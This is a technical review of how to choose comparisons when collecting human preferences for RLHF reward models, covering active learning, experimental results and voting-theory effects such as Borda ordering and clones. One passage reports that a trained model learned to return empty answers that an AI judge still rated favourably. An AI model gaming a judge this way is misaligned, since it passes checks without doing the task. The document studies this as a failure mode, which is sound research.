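An annotator might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. This could happen if she judges responses on accuracy, clarity and tone, and always picks the one that is better on two of the three. Each criterion then acts like a voter in a Condorcet cycle, and no ranking that a sorting method could return would match all her preferences.

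Slips produce cycles too. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Bradley-Terry noise alone creates a cycle in 13% of cases, rising to 25% if all three are equally good. One cycle is therefore weak evidence that an annotator has no consistent ranking. The questioner would need to repeat the comparisons and see whether the same cycle returns. Splits and rankings can't reveal cycles, because any answer in those formats is transitive.

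Choi and colleagues assume transitivity when they build ranked lists of robot clips, but acknowledge that it may not always hold. They tested their method with simulated annotators who gave wrong answers up to 30% of the time. On a lever-pulling task, ranked lists with 30% errors still worked better than separate pairs with no errors when both used the same reward formula. This is encouraging evidence that ranked lists can tolerate mistakes, but it is weak evidence about stable preference cycles, because the simulated annotators' answers were based on a true ranking.

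Longer lists might also tire annotators, but the evidence is indirect. Lower agreement on larger sets doesn't establish fatigue, because slips alone would reduce two annotators' agreement on the best response to 48% in the four-response example. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their annotators on 38% and 46% of such choices, and with one another on about 60%, so there is no clear sign of an effect beyond slips at four options.

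*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of responses. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who switched between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree. Long lists could make answers worse if they discourage rereading, although the annotators who reread may have had easier pairs. A project could test for fatigue by placing the same two responses in lists of two, four and eight, and checking how often each annotator orders them the same way.

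## Choosing which responses to compare when the goal is a reward function

Choosing comparisons more carefully can't save many of them when an annotator ranks eight responses to one prompt, because merge sort is already within one comparison of the minimum. But developers usually have thousands of prompts and can generate far more responses than people could judge, so they also have to decide which responses to show annotators.

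Active learning means letting the learning system make that choice. It is the counterpart of incremental elicitation in reward modelling, and it works in a loop:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons collected so far, and estimate how uncertain its predictions are.
2. Estimate how useful it would be to compare each available pair of responses, and send the most useful pairs to annotators.
3. Add the answers to the training data and start again.

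When the goal is a reward function, the questioner's uncertainty is the range of reward functions that fit the answers so far, whereas in an election it is the set of rankings each voter might still have. Researchers largely agree on the elicitation loop, but not on what makes a pair of responses useful to compare.

### Asking only about rewards that matter

One approach uses minimax regret, the criterion that Lu and Boutilier apply to elections. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to tasks in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation. People find it hard to put exact numbers on all these rewards, so Regan and Boutilier start with a lowest and highest possible value for each one and narrow the range with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 7.

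Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes, and the questioner knows only these limits:

| Route | Lowest value | Highest value | Max regret of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 9 |

If the robot takes A, it loses at most 3, which happens if A is worth 6 and B is worth 9. The questioner asks whether B is worth at least 7. If it is, the robot takes B and loses at most 1, because A is worth no more than 8. If it isn't, the robot takes A and again loses at most 1. The questioner doesn't need to ask about C, because its highest possible value is below A's lowest.

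In a longer task, one reward can affect many possible plans. Regan and Boutilier therefore search for the reward function that would make the current plan look worst, and for the plan that would be best under that function. Together, these serve the same purpose as the adversarial witness in an election.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) used a similar idea in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* to choose which robot behaviours a person should compare. They assume that the person judges a path by a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Different weights can lead to the same best path, so a question that only distinguishes between such weights does not help find that path. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

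One method finds two paths that could each be the person's favourite, given her answers so far, and picks the pair for which mistaking one for the other would be the worst error. In simulations, it learned good behaviour from fewer questions than an established method. The questions were also easier to answer, because the person would like one path much more than the other.

Bıyık compares maximum regret with mutual information, which selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Maximum regret takes less computation because the robot doesn't have to work through the consequences of each possible answer. But it requires each of the two behaviours in a question to be the best one under some plausible set of weights. This is hard to do with language models, since nobody can search all possible texts for the best one. Developers usually generate a limited number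 of responses and choose among those.

### Four rules that choose four different pairs

Suppose a reward model estimates the reward gap for each of four pairs of responses and expresses its uncertainty about each gap as a standard deviation. The last two columns show the scores that two of the selection rules use, assuming the uncertainty is normally distributed.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty about the gap | Chance that the better response wins | Uncertainty about that chance | Fisher score |
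|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52% | 5 points | 0.010 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 11 points | 0.059 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.0 | 92% | 9 points | 0.070 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.5 | 98% | 1 point | 0.004 |

A near-tie rule chooses pair A, which has the smallest estimated gap, on the theory that an annotator's answer is most informative when it is hardest to predict. But the reward model already estimates with little uncertainty that these two responses are about equally good, so another answer would be close to random and add little information.

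Choosing the pair with the greatest variance in the predicted choice avoids this problem and selects pair B. Developers can measure this variance with an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random values and train on the same data. If they all predict 52%, the pair is a known near tie. If half predict 30% and half predict 90%, an answer would show which half to trust. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." have the lowest variance of any pair because they mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

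Rules based on Fisher information choose pair C. A common version, called D-optimal design, chooses the comparison that most reduces the overall range of plausible reward functions. If *p* is the predicted chance that one response wins and *s* is the uncertainty about the gap, this means choosing the pair with the largest value of

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains that one part of such a score favours exploring unfamiliar responses and the other avoids trivial comparisons. The variance in the predicted choice is roughly [*p*(1 − *p*)]²*s*² when the uncertainty is small, so it penalises clear pairs more heavily, which is why the two rules give different results for B and C.

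A largest-margin rule selects pair D. The argument for this choice is that the label is very likely to be correct and that a clear contrast may be a better training example for a language model. However, labeling the pair seems wasteful because the reward model can already predict the answer with 98% confidence.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that uses D-optimal design to choose the annotator as well as the conversation, based on an estimate of how consistently each annotator follows the underlying rewards. If two responses are equally good, an answer from an annotator who is twice as consistent as another is four times as informative under the method's formula. If the rewards differ by 2, the more consistent annotator's answer is about a third less informative than the other's, because it can be predicted almost with certainty.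 The most consistent annotators are therefore most useful for comparing responses with similar rewards.

### Are near ties worth settling?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design and similar rules give too little weight to the estimated gap itself. A gap whose plausible values run from 2 to 6 is more uncertain than one whose values run from −0.5 to 1, but only in the second case is it unclear which response is better. Their simpler method scores each pair by taking the margin of error for its gap and subtracting the size of the estimated gap. With a margin of two standard deviations, it chooses pair B in the table.

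Zhao and Jun show how much the choice of comparisons can matter with a deliberately simple case. There are *d* pairs of responses, and an answer about one pair reveals nothing about the others. The gap in reward between the two responses is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. The number of answers needed to settle which response is better grows like 1/gap². A rule that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty spreads them almost equally across the pairs, so its total grows like *d*/ε². Zhao and Jun's method drops a pair once its order is clear, so its total grows like *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs 200 questions and the uncertainty rule needs 10,000.

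Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair, however close. Under a regret-based method, a questioner who can tolerate losing 0.1 in reward has no reason to spend half her questions on the last pair, because getting it wrong loses only that much. Some near ties do matter for a reward model, since two responses that look similar overall may differ in a way that becomes important elsewhere. But the case for settling all of them is weaker than it appears from the numbers.

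Zhao and Jun also tested their method on human labels from HH-RLHF, training only the last layer of a reward model and requesting 50 labels at a time. The resulting reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using random selection, D-optimal design or three other selection rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while choosing pairs near a tie gave slow progress at first and caught up later. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight new responses, the gain over D-optimal design was smaller, and some confidence intervals for the gains included zero.

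Choosing only near ties to compare failed badly in one simulation. All the close pairs differed along the same feature direction, so comparing them gave little information about the other directions.

### What produced the tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved the largest reported reduction in labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance that conventional training reached with 200,000. All the labels were simulated. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored each response, and the preferred response was then drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

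They compared four ways of training:

| Version | Which model writes the responses | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random |
| Periodic | A new model trained after every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Greatest variance in predicted choice among 16 responses |

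The tenfold saving compares the last row with the first, so it combines two changes. In offline training, all the labels are about responses from the starting model, and they become less relevant as training changes what the model writes. Online training keeps collecting labels on the model's current responses, which would help even if developers chose every pair at random.

Only the difference between the last two rows shows the benefit of choosing the questions. The information-directed version also has a slightly more complex final layer, but adding such a layer to the other versions didn't improve them. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and choosing pairs by uncertainty each brought enormous gains, but the tenfold figure doesn't separate their contributions.

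Some of the online gain also depended on a fix to the training method, unrelated to how responses were chosen for comparison. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for each response.

Beyond the tenfold reduction in labels they measured, they project that a million labels could eventually be as effective as a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. This projection comes from fitting a curve to the results and extending it. The curve for offline training would have to remain accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment, and a small error in its slope could change the projected reduction severalfold.

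The computer scores all 16 responses, and the annotator reads only the selected pair. If the tenfold reduction in labels held for human annotators, it would also cut their reading about tenfold, as long as the selected responses weren't unusually long.

### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The active method first selected the prompts for which the language model was least certain what to write, then selected the response pairs with the largest reward gap. As a substitute for each response's reward, it used how much training had changed that response's probability.

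The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting versions on prompts that test harmlessness, according to two of the stronger AI judges. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma, 2 billion | 73.6% | 72.7% |
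| GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3 billion | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma, 2 billion | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random pairs did better in five of the six cases. Most of the differences are too small for three runs to establish much, but the gap of almost 19 points for Qwen is far larger than the variation between runs.

Active selection did help when training was unstable. With a judge called Beaver, Gemma lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general ability tests when it trained on random pairs, and almost nothing with active selection. In one such collapse, Gemma learned to answer every prompt with empty text, yet the judge still rated it above the starting model more than 70% of the time. Results with random pairs varied widely between runs, so active selection may mainly have prevented occasional collapses.

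It was also slow, taking 181 seconds instead of 9 for each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model. The extra time matters more when an AI labels the pairs than when a person does. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for the processor, it costs about 14 cents per cycle, which is far more than Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for an AI label but far less than their estimate for a human one.

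### Why the results differ

The two studies used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs from the current language model, so their baseline already benefited from online training. Much of DeepMind's tenfold saving would therefore not show up in their comparison. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already informative enough that choosing among them adds little.

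The two methods also use nearly opposite rules for selecting pairs. DeepMind's method selects pairs whose outcome the reward models predict differently, while the method Oh and colleagues tested selects pairs with the largest estimated gap between responses. A large gap often means that the answer is predictable. Oh and colleagues' result is evidence against one active method in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they say that other methods might do better.

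But large gaps aren't always a bad choice. Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules on the same prompts and used each resulting dataset to train both a reward model and a language model with DPO. The scores below show the improvement on standard tests, in percentage points:

| Pair selected | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the choice | 29.7 | 1.6 |
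| Two responses that might each be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| A likely best and a likely worst response | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for language models as significant. By these thresholds, choosing the most uncertain pair was not clearly better than choosing random pairs for the reward model, and was worse for the language model. The two rules that favoured large gaps performed best for both models.

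Melikidze and colleagues got better results from language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with the large-gap rules than on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset. Random pairs were also a stronger baseline for reward models than for language models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from variety than from large differences in quality.

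Differences in the available responses may explain why large gaps worked here but not for Oh and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 language models of very different sizes, so a large estimated gap usually reflected a real difference in quality. Oh and colleagues took all their responses from one language model and estimated the gaps with that same model, so some of the largest gaps may have been errors in its estimates. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

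The rule in the third row of the table is the most like an election, because it compares likely winners to find the best response. The reward model trained on those comparisons was more than 5 points worse than the one trained on random pairs. Two strong responses are often hard to tell apart, and comparing them gives little information about what makes a response bad.

### Answers from people

The answers in these language-model experiments came from AI judges or existing datasets. The mistakes of a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry formula depend only on the reward gap, not on fatigue. Real annotators might find the selected pairs harder than random ones, especially if the selection rule favours responses with similar rewards.

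*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested active learning by having people choose between movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm carried a cup of coffee and had to stay away from a laptop and a person. The robot had already seen demonstrations that taught some of these aims well and others badly. In the standard method, the robot starts with all the beliefs it formed from the demonstrations and has to use its first questions to correct the wrong ones. In the new method, it discards its beliefs about the badly taught aims and keeps the rest.

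Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The new starting beliefs significantly improved what the robot learned, even though the robot chose questions by the same mutual-information rule in every condition. Telling people which aim the robot was unsure about also helped, and the two changes together worked better than either alone. The explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

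The researchers told the robot which aims the demonstrations had taught badly, but a real system would have to work this out. In simulations that required this, the new starting beliefs improved results by 13% on average after five questions. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

These results are encouraging for active learning with people, but they come from a robot that needed to learn only a few weights. They also show that a selection rule depends on its uncertainty estimate. If a reward model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, most of the rules above won't select the questions that could correct it.

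### Why one answer can save questions about other prompts

In DeepMind's experiment, each prompt was unique and received a single comparison, so there was no partial ranking to complete and no further preferences could be inferred by transitivity. The saving in human feedback must therefore have come from the reward model generalizing from comparisons on some prompts to others.

For example, suppose a reward model has just two features, accuracy and warmth, and the weight of each has a variance of 4. An annotator compares two answers about South African politics that are equally warm but differ by one unit in accuracy. Initially, the model gives each answer a 50% probability of winning. By the Fisher calculation, the annotator's choice halves the variance of the accuracy weight, from 4 to 2.

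This also halves the variance of the reward gap between two recipes that differ by one unit in accuracy, even though no annotator has read them. The variance for two recipes that differ only in warmth is still 4, so the next question should be about warmth, and it could be on any prompt.

When items share no features, choosing comparisons carefully reduces the number needed only for the list being ranked. In the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, the 100 items had unrelated values. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, paired items that seemed about equally likely to win. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Comparing every pair and adding up the wins, a method they call Borda–Copeland, needed more than 15,000, so it had to repeat all 4,950 comparisons several times.

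That is a large saving, but 2,500 comparisons is still about half of all possible pairs. The answers would also give no information about a new item, so a developer with a thousand prompts would have to repeat the process for each one.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses prompts and responses together, to make use of what a label on one pair of responses reveals about others. For each pair, it calculates how a label would change the language model's parameters. Pairs that would change them in similar ways probably provide similar information, so the method looks for pairs unlike those already labelled. Short texts tend to produce larger changes, and Lin and colleagues correct for this so that the method doesn't favour short responses. They report better results than earlier selection methods on several models and datasets. DeepMind's method chose only the responses, and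 Asghari and colleagues suggest choosing the prompts as well as a possible improvement.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulate devices that assist a person's movement. Each person's body responds differently, so the system has to learn every user's preferences from scratch. They still judge a question by how much it would reduce uncertainty about settings the user hasn't tried, because trying a setting always reduces uncertainty about that setting, even if the system learns little that is more general. In their simulations, this rule needed fewer questions than choosing by mutual information.

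These studies leave out the extra reading that learning across prompts requires of annotators. With one question per prompt, annotators have to read a new prompt every time, which gives up the roughly threefold saving from ranking eight summaries of a long passage together. That saving is smaller than the tenfold one in DeepMind's simulation, but it doesn't depend on a simulated annotator. Developers could try to get both savings by using the reward model to choose three or four responses to each prompt and having an annotator rank them together.

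## When annotators disagree, the choice of questions changes the result

When annotators want different things, the scores a reward model learns depend on which pairs the developers asked about, because training has to merge the annotators' answers into one score per response. If annotators shared the same preferences and differed only through random slips, leaving out some pairs would make the model less precise, but enough answers about the other pairs would still put the responses in the right order.

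### Why the fitted order follows the Borda count

As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*, a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons puts alternatives in the same order as the Borda count. Write *r*(*a*) for the fitted reward of alternative *a*, σ for the logistic function, and *p*(*a* ≻ *c*) for the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *c*. At the best fit, every alternative satisfies

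$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of contests the model predicts *a* will win, and the right side is the number *a* actually won, counting a 60% share as 0.6 of a win. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by actual wins, which is the Borda order.

The proof assumes unlimited answers, a reward model that can give any alternative any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random, so that every alternative is compared with the same others equally often. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give the equation for other ways of drawing pairs, which multiplies each term on both sides by how often the developers asked about that pair. Two alternatives can then be compared with different mixes of others, and the link to the Borda count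 no longer holds.

Developers may choose a voting rule without realising it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit voting rules, which operate even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

### Three responses and two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each rival by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner. Everyone prefers B to C. For every 100 annotators, the Borda scores are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C.

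If the developers ask about all three pairs equally often, the fitted model puts B first:

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. The best fit matches each response's total wins (1.2 for A, 1.4 for B) but gets the percentage for every pair wrong. It ranks B above A, although most people prefer A to B.

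Now suppose the developers notice that everyone agrees about B and C, and stop asking about that pair. The table shows the fitted rewards as that pair's share of the questions falls, with the remaining questions split equally between the other two pairs. Only the differences between rewards matter, so A's reward is set to 0.

| Questions about B against C | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
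| 1 in 3 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 | B, A, C |
| 1 in 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | A and B tie, then C |
| 1 in 21 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 | A, B, C |
| None | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | A, then B and C tie |

In the last row, B and C have each lost to A by the same margin and the model has no other evidence about them, so it gives them equal rewards even though every annotator prefers the same one of the two. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that with three alternatives whose feature positions don't lie on one line, a finite Bradley-Terry fit to complete comparisons always respects unanimous preferences. The failure here is therefore caused by skipping the comparison between B and C.

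The third row is closer to what would happen in practice, because developers usually find out that annotators agree by asking them. With 100 answers on each disputed pair and 10 comparing B with C, the model predicts that B beats C only 59% of the time, although all ten annotators chose B.

Not every selection rule causes this. D-optimal design selects pairs using the model's own predictions, and by my calculation it would continue to devote just over a quarter of its questions to B against C, which leaves B in first place. A rule that drops a pair once its order looks clear, like Zhao and Jun's, would soon concentrate on A against B. If the other two pairs share the remaining questions equally, A moves into first place once more than half of all questions are about A against B.

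Rules that skip a pair because a few annotators agreed on it are even riskier. When opinion is split 60 to 40, three annotators chosen at random all give the same answer 28% of the time.

Neither A nor B is obviously the better winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an almost identical example in which 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while nearly everyone values B at about 3. B wins the Borda count, although a majority prefers A and A has the higher average value. With other numbers, B could have the higher average.

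Comparisons alone can't settle this. Suppose half of a group gains 3 from choosing one response over another and the other half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. If the gains were 1 and the losses 3, the average would be a loss of 1, but the comparisons would split 50–50 in both cases. A developer may reasonably prefer either outcome in the A, B, C example, but the decision shouldn't depend on which questions seemed safe to skip.

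### What a declared voting rule would allow

A questioner who has chosen the voting rule in advance can also skip questions, but she first checks how the missing answers could affect the result. Suppose 100 voters have the same preferences and each has compared A with B and A with C.

She can stop if the rule is to elect the Condorcet winner, because A has won both of its contests and no answer about B and C can change that. Under the Borda count, she has to ask more questions to be sure of the winner. A has 120 points, while B and C each have 40 plus one for every voter who prefers it to the other, so either could still reach 140. Choosing A now would risk a loss of up to 20 points, or 0.2 per voter, while choosing B would risk up to 100. A regret-based method would choose A as the safest option so far and either accept the possible 20-point loss or ask more questions. B is certain to win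 once 81 voters have said they prefer it to C.

The same pair can therefore be irrelevant under one rule and decide the result under another. Bradley-Terry training doesn't check whether an unanswered pair could change the result. It leaves the pair out of the loss, and the other answers determine what the model predicts for it.

With a large pool of annotators, the questioner could settle for statistical confidence. Given the results for the other two pairs, B wins the Borda count if more than 80% of annotators prefer B to C. If fourteen randomly chosen annotators all preferred B, that would establish such a majority with 95% confidence. She could then safely stop asking about the pair, as long as she still gave it full weight in the count.

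### Comparing only neighbours

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and answers according to her own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter β for how reliably she picks the response she values more. If she chooses a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

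At that value, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 when each person answers only one question, however many people answer. RLHF's distortion stays below 5.5 if the pairs are drawn independently and the policy may move freely away from its starting point. If the developers can choose which responses are compared, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

The proof builds a list of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before but is worse on average. Three equally large groups value the first response at 1/3. To make the next one, take the group that likes the current response most, reduce its value to zero, and give each of the other two groups slightly less than half of what that group lost. Two groups out of three then prefer the new response. With β = 5, the first four look like this:

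| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Wins against the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.27 | 55.0% |

If annotators almost always compare neighbouring responses on the list, the fitted rewards rise from each response to the next, and a policy trained on them chooses the last. Annotators would prefer response 1 to response 4 by 56% to 44%, but they are rarely asked to compare the two. As the list grows, the average value of the last response falls towards zero.

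This is a constructed worst case that real responses are unlikely to match. But methods that pair items of similar estimated quality, such as sorting and Swiss-system tournaments, do mostly compare neighbours. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes and deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often. Whether this distorts the actual rankings is an open question.

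The results of Gölz and colleagues also give a reason to compare responses that the policy is likely to write. In another of their constructions, one of three responses appears in nearly every comparison, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model stops the policy from using it. The policy has to choose between the other two, which annotators have hardly ever compared with each other. The fitted reward model gets that pair wrong, and the loss can grow exponentially with β. They don't establish how well RLHF does when the compared responses come from the starting model.

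Nash learning from human feedback avoids both problems. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. To do this, it uses the win rate for each pair of responses instead of one reward per response. Its distortion never exceeds 2.34, the best possible limit, as long as every pair has some chance of being drawn. In the example with two groups, it chooses A whether the developers ask about B and C often or almost never, because how often they ask about a pair affects only how precisely they know its win rate.

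### Unanimity when responses share features

A reward model can contradict a preference that all annotators share even when no questions are skipped. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that calculate a weighted sum of features, and assumed that each annotator's preferences also follow from such a sum. They tested two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one response above another whenever all annotators do. If the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce that ranking. Bradley-Terry training fails both axioms, even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Training with a wide range of similar loss functions also fails both.

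The counterexample uses two features. One group of annotators wants more of both, and the other wants only less of the first. Three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the groups rank them in opposite orders. With suitable group sizes, the best-fitting model rewards only the first feature. The counterexample then adds near-copies of the responses, including one that differs from (0, 0) by a small decrease in the first feature and a slightly larger increase in the second. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the model ranks it lower because it has less of the first feature. The two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, which is dominated by the larger, disputed differences.

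Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the choice of data can prevent this failure. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often, the fitted model matches every unanimous preference, including those about responses that nobody has compared, but it can still contradict the majority.

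Developers can rescale the differences to equal length without collecting new labels. Covering all directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features, and active learning does nearly the opposite, since its selection rules are designed to concentrate on some directions. The result is also more relevant to a few written principles, which Hollender and Kraiczy treat as the voters, than to a crowd, because, as they note, large groups of people rarely agree unanimously on anything.

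Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule for choosing the weights that is based on head-to-head victories and satisfies both axioms. They assume that each annotator supplies a full ranking, which would be a lot of work if annotators had to provide it directly.

### Near-copies count as extra opponents

The set of responses also affects the result. In the example with two groups, suppose the language model writes three more versions of A with only a few words changed, and annotators split evenly between the versions. For every 100 annotators, A now scores 60 against B, 60 against C and 50 against each of the three copies, for a total of 270. B scores 40 against each of the four versions of A and 100 against C, for a total of 260, so A overtakes B even though nobody's opinion has changed.

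Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard training has this weakness and propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then share roughly the weight one of them would have had alone, and adding another changes the fitted rewards only slightly.

They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the texts and simulate three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after they added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards both times. They built this single example to show the effect, and they make no claim about how often near-copies cause this problem in practice.

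The weights need no additional labels, but the theory assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses. In a typical dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative, so that all comparisons between the same two groups can be pooled.

### Choosing whom to ask

Selection rules can choose annotators as well as questions. Dai and Fleisig observe that in RLHF, unlike in an election, nothing guarantees which people judge which alternatives. That alone can make the pooled preferences circular. If only the 60% group compares A with B, and only the 40% group compares A with C, then in the pooled answers A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each unanimously. The best fit gives all three the same reward, even though no annotator has circular preferences and there is a clear majority winner.

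Methods for choosing annotators, like the D-optimal one mentioned earlier, mostly look for people who consistently follow a shared reward *r*. In the usual model, which Liu and colleagues describe, annotator *j* prefers one response to another with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)]\big)$$

An annotator with β = 0 answers at random. Some versions of the model let reliability vary with the annotator's background or the type of prompt, since a person may judge code well and poetry badly.

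When people want different things, this model counts their disagreement as carelessness. With the rewards that came from asking about all three pairs equally, estimating β from each group's own answers gives about 1.9 for the 60% group and about 0.3 for the 40% group, although nobody in either group has made a mistake. If a selector used these estimates to choose reliable annotators for close comparisons, it would choose mainly from the 60% group. The fitted order would then move towards that group's order, and the smaller group would lose influence because it had been outvoted.

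Repeating questions helps separate slips from lasting disagreement and would reveal the mistake. It requires a few extra labels per person and should happen before any rule reduces the number of questions someone gets.

### What the remedies cost in labels

The simplest remedy for uneven questioning is to reweight the answers. If annotators compared B with C 10 times and the other pairs 100 times each, counting each of those 10 answers ten times restores the balance but doesn't supply the missing information. Even if all 10 answers agree, up to 26% of people could still disagree, at 95% confidence, which is why the earlier calculation required 14. Reweighting can't help when a pair has no answers, so a selector should keep asking about every relevant type of pair at some minimum rate and record that rate.

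Choosing the aggregation rule first takes no extra effort and lets developers work out which questions to ask. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning what share of people prefers each response in a pair and then applying the voting rule, so that developers can change the rule without retraining. This works for the Borda count and majority rule. But among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, only Borda and its rescaled versions can be computed from those shares, so a developer who wants to use plurality has to ask people for their favourite responses.

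Another option, distributional preference learning, needs no new labels but only detects disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tried it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each pair. The texts could explain 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both. This drop correctly indicated a conflict between the two criteria.

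The predicted range can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a language model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13% of the time when it scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, since the same model's average scores were higher for the harmful response 32% of the time.

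Modelling groups or individuals requires several answers from each person. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. They might form two equal camps, one ranking the responses A, B, C and the other C, B, A, or all six rankings might be equally common. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person about both A versus B and B versus C can. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C if there are two camps, compared with only a third of them if all rankings are equally common. The total number of labels needn't rise, but the developers have to record who gave each one.

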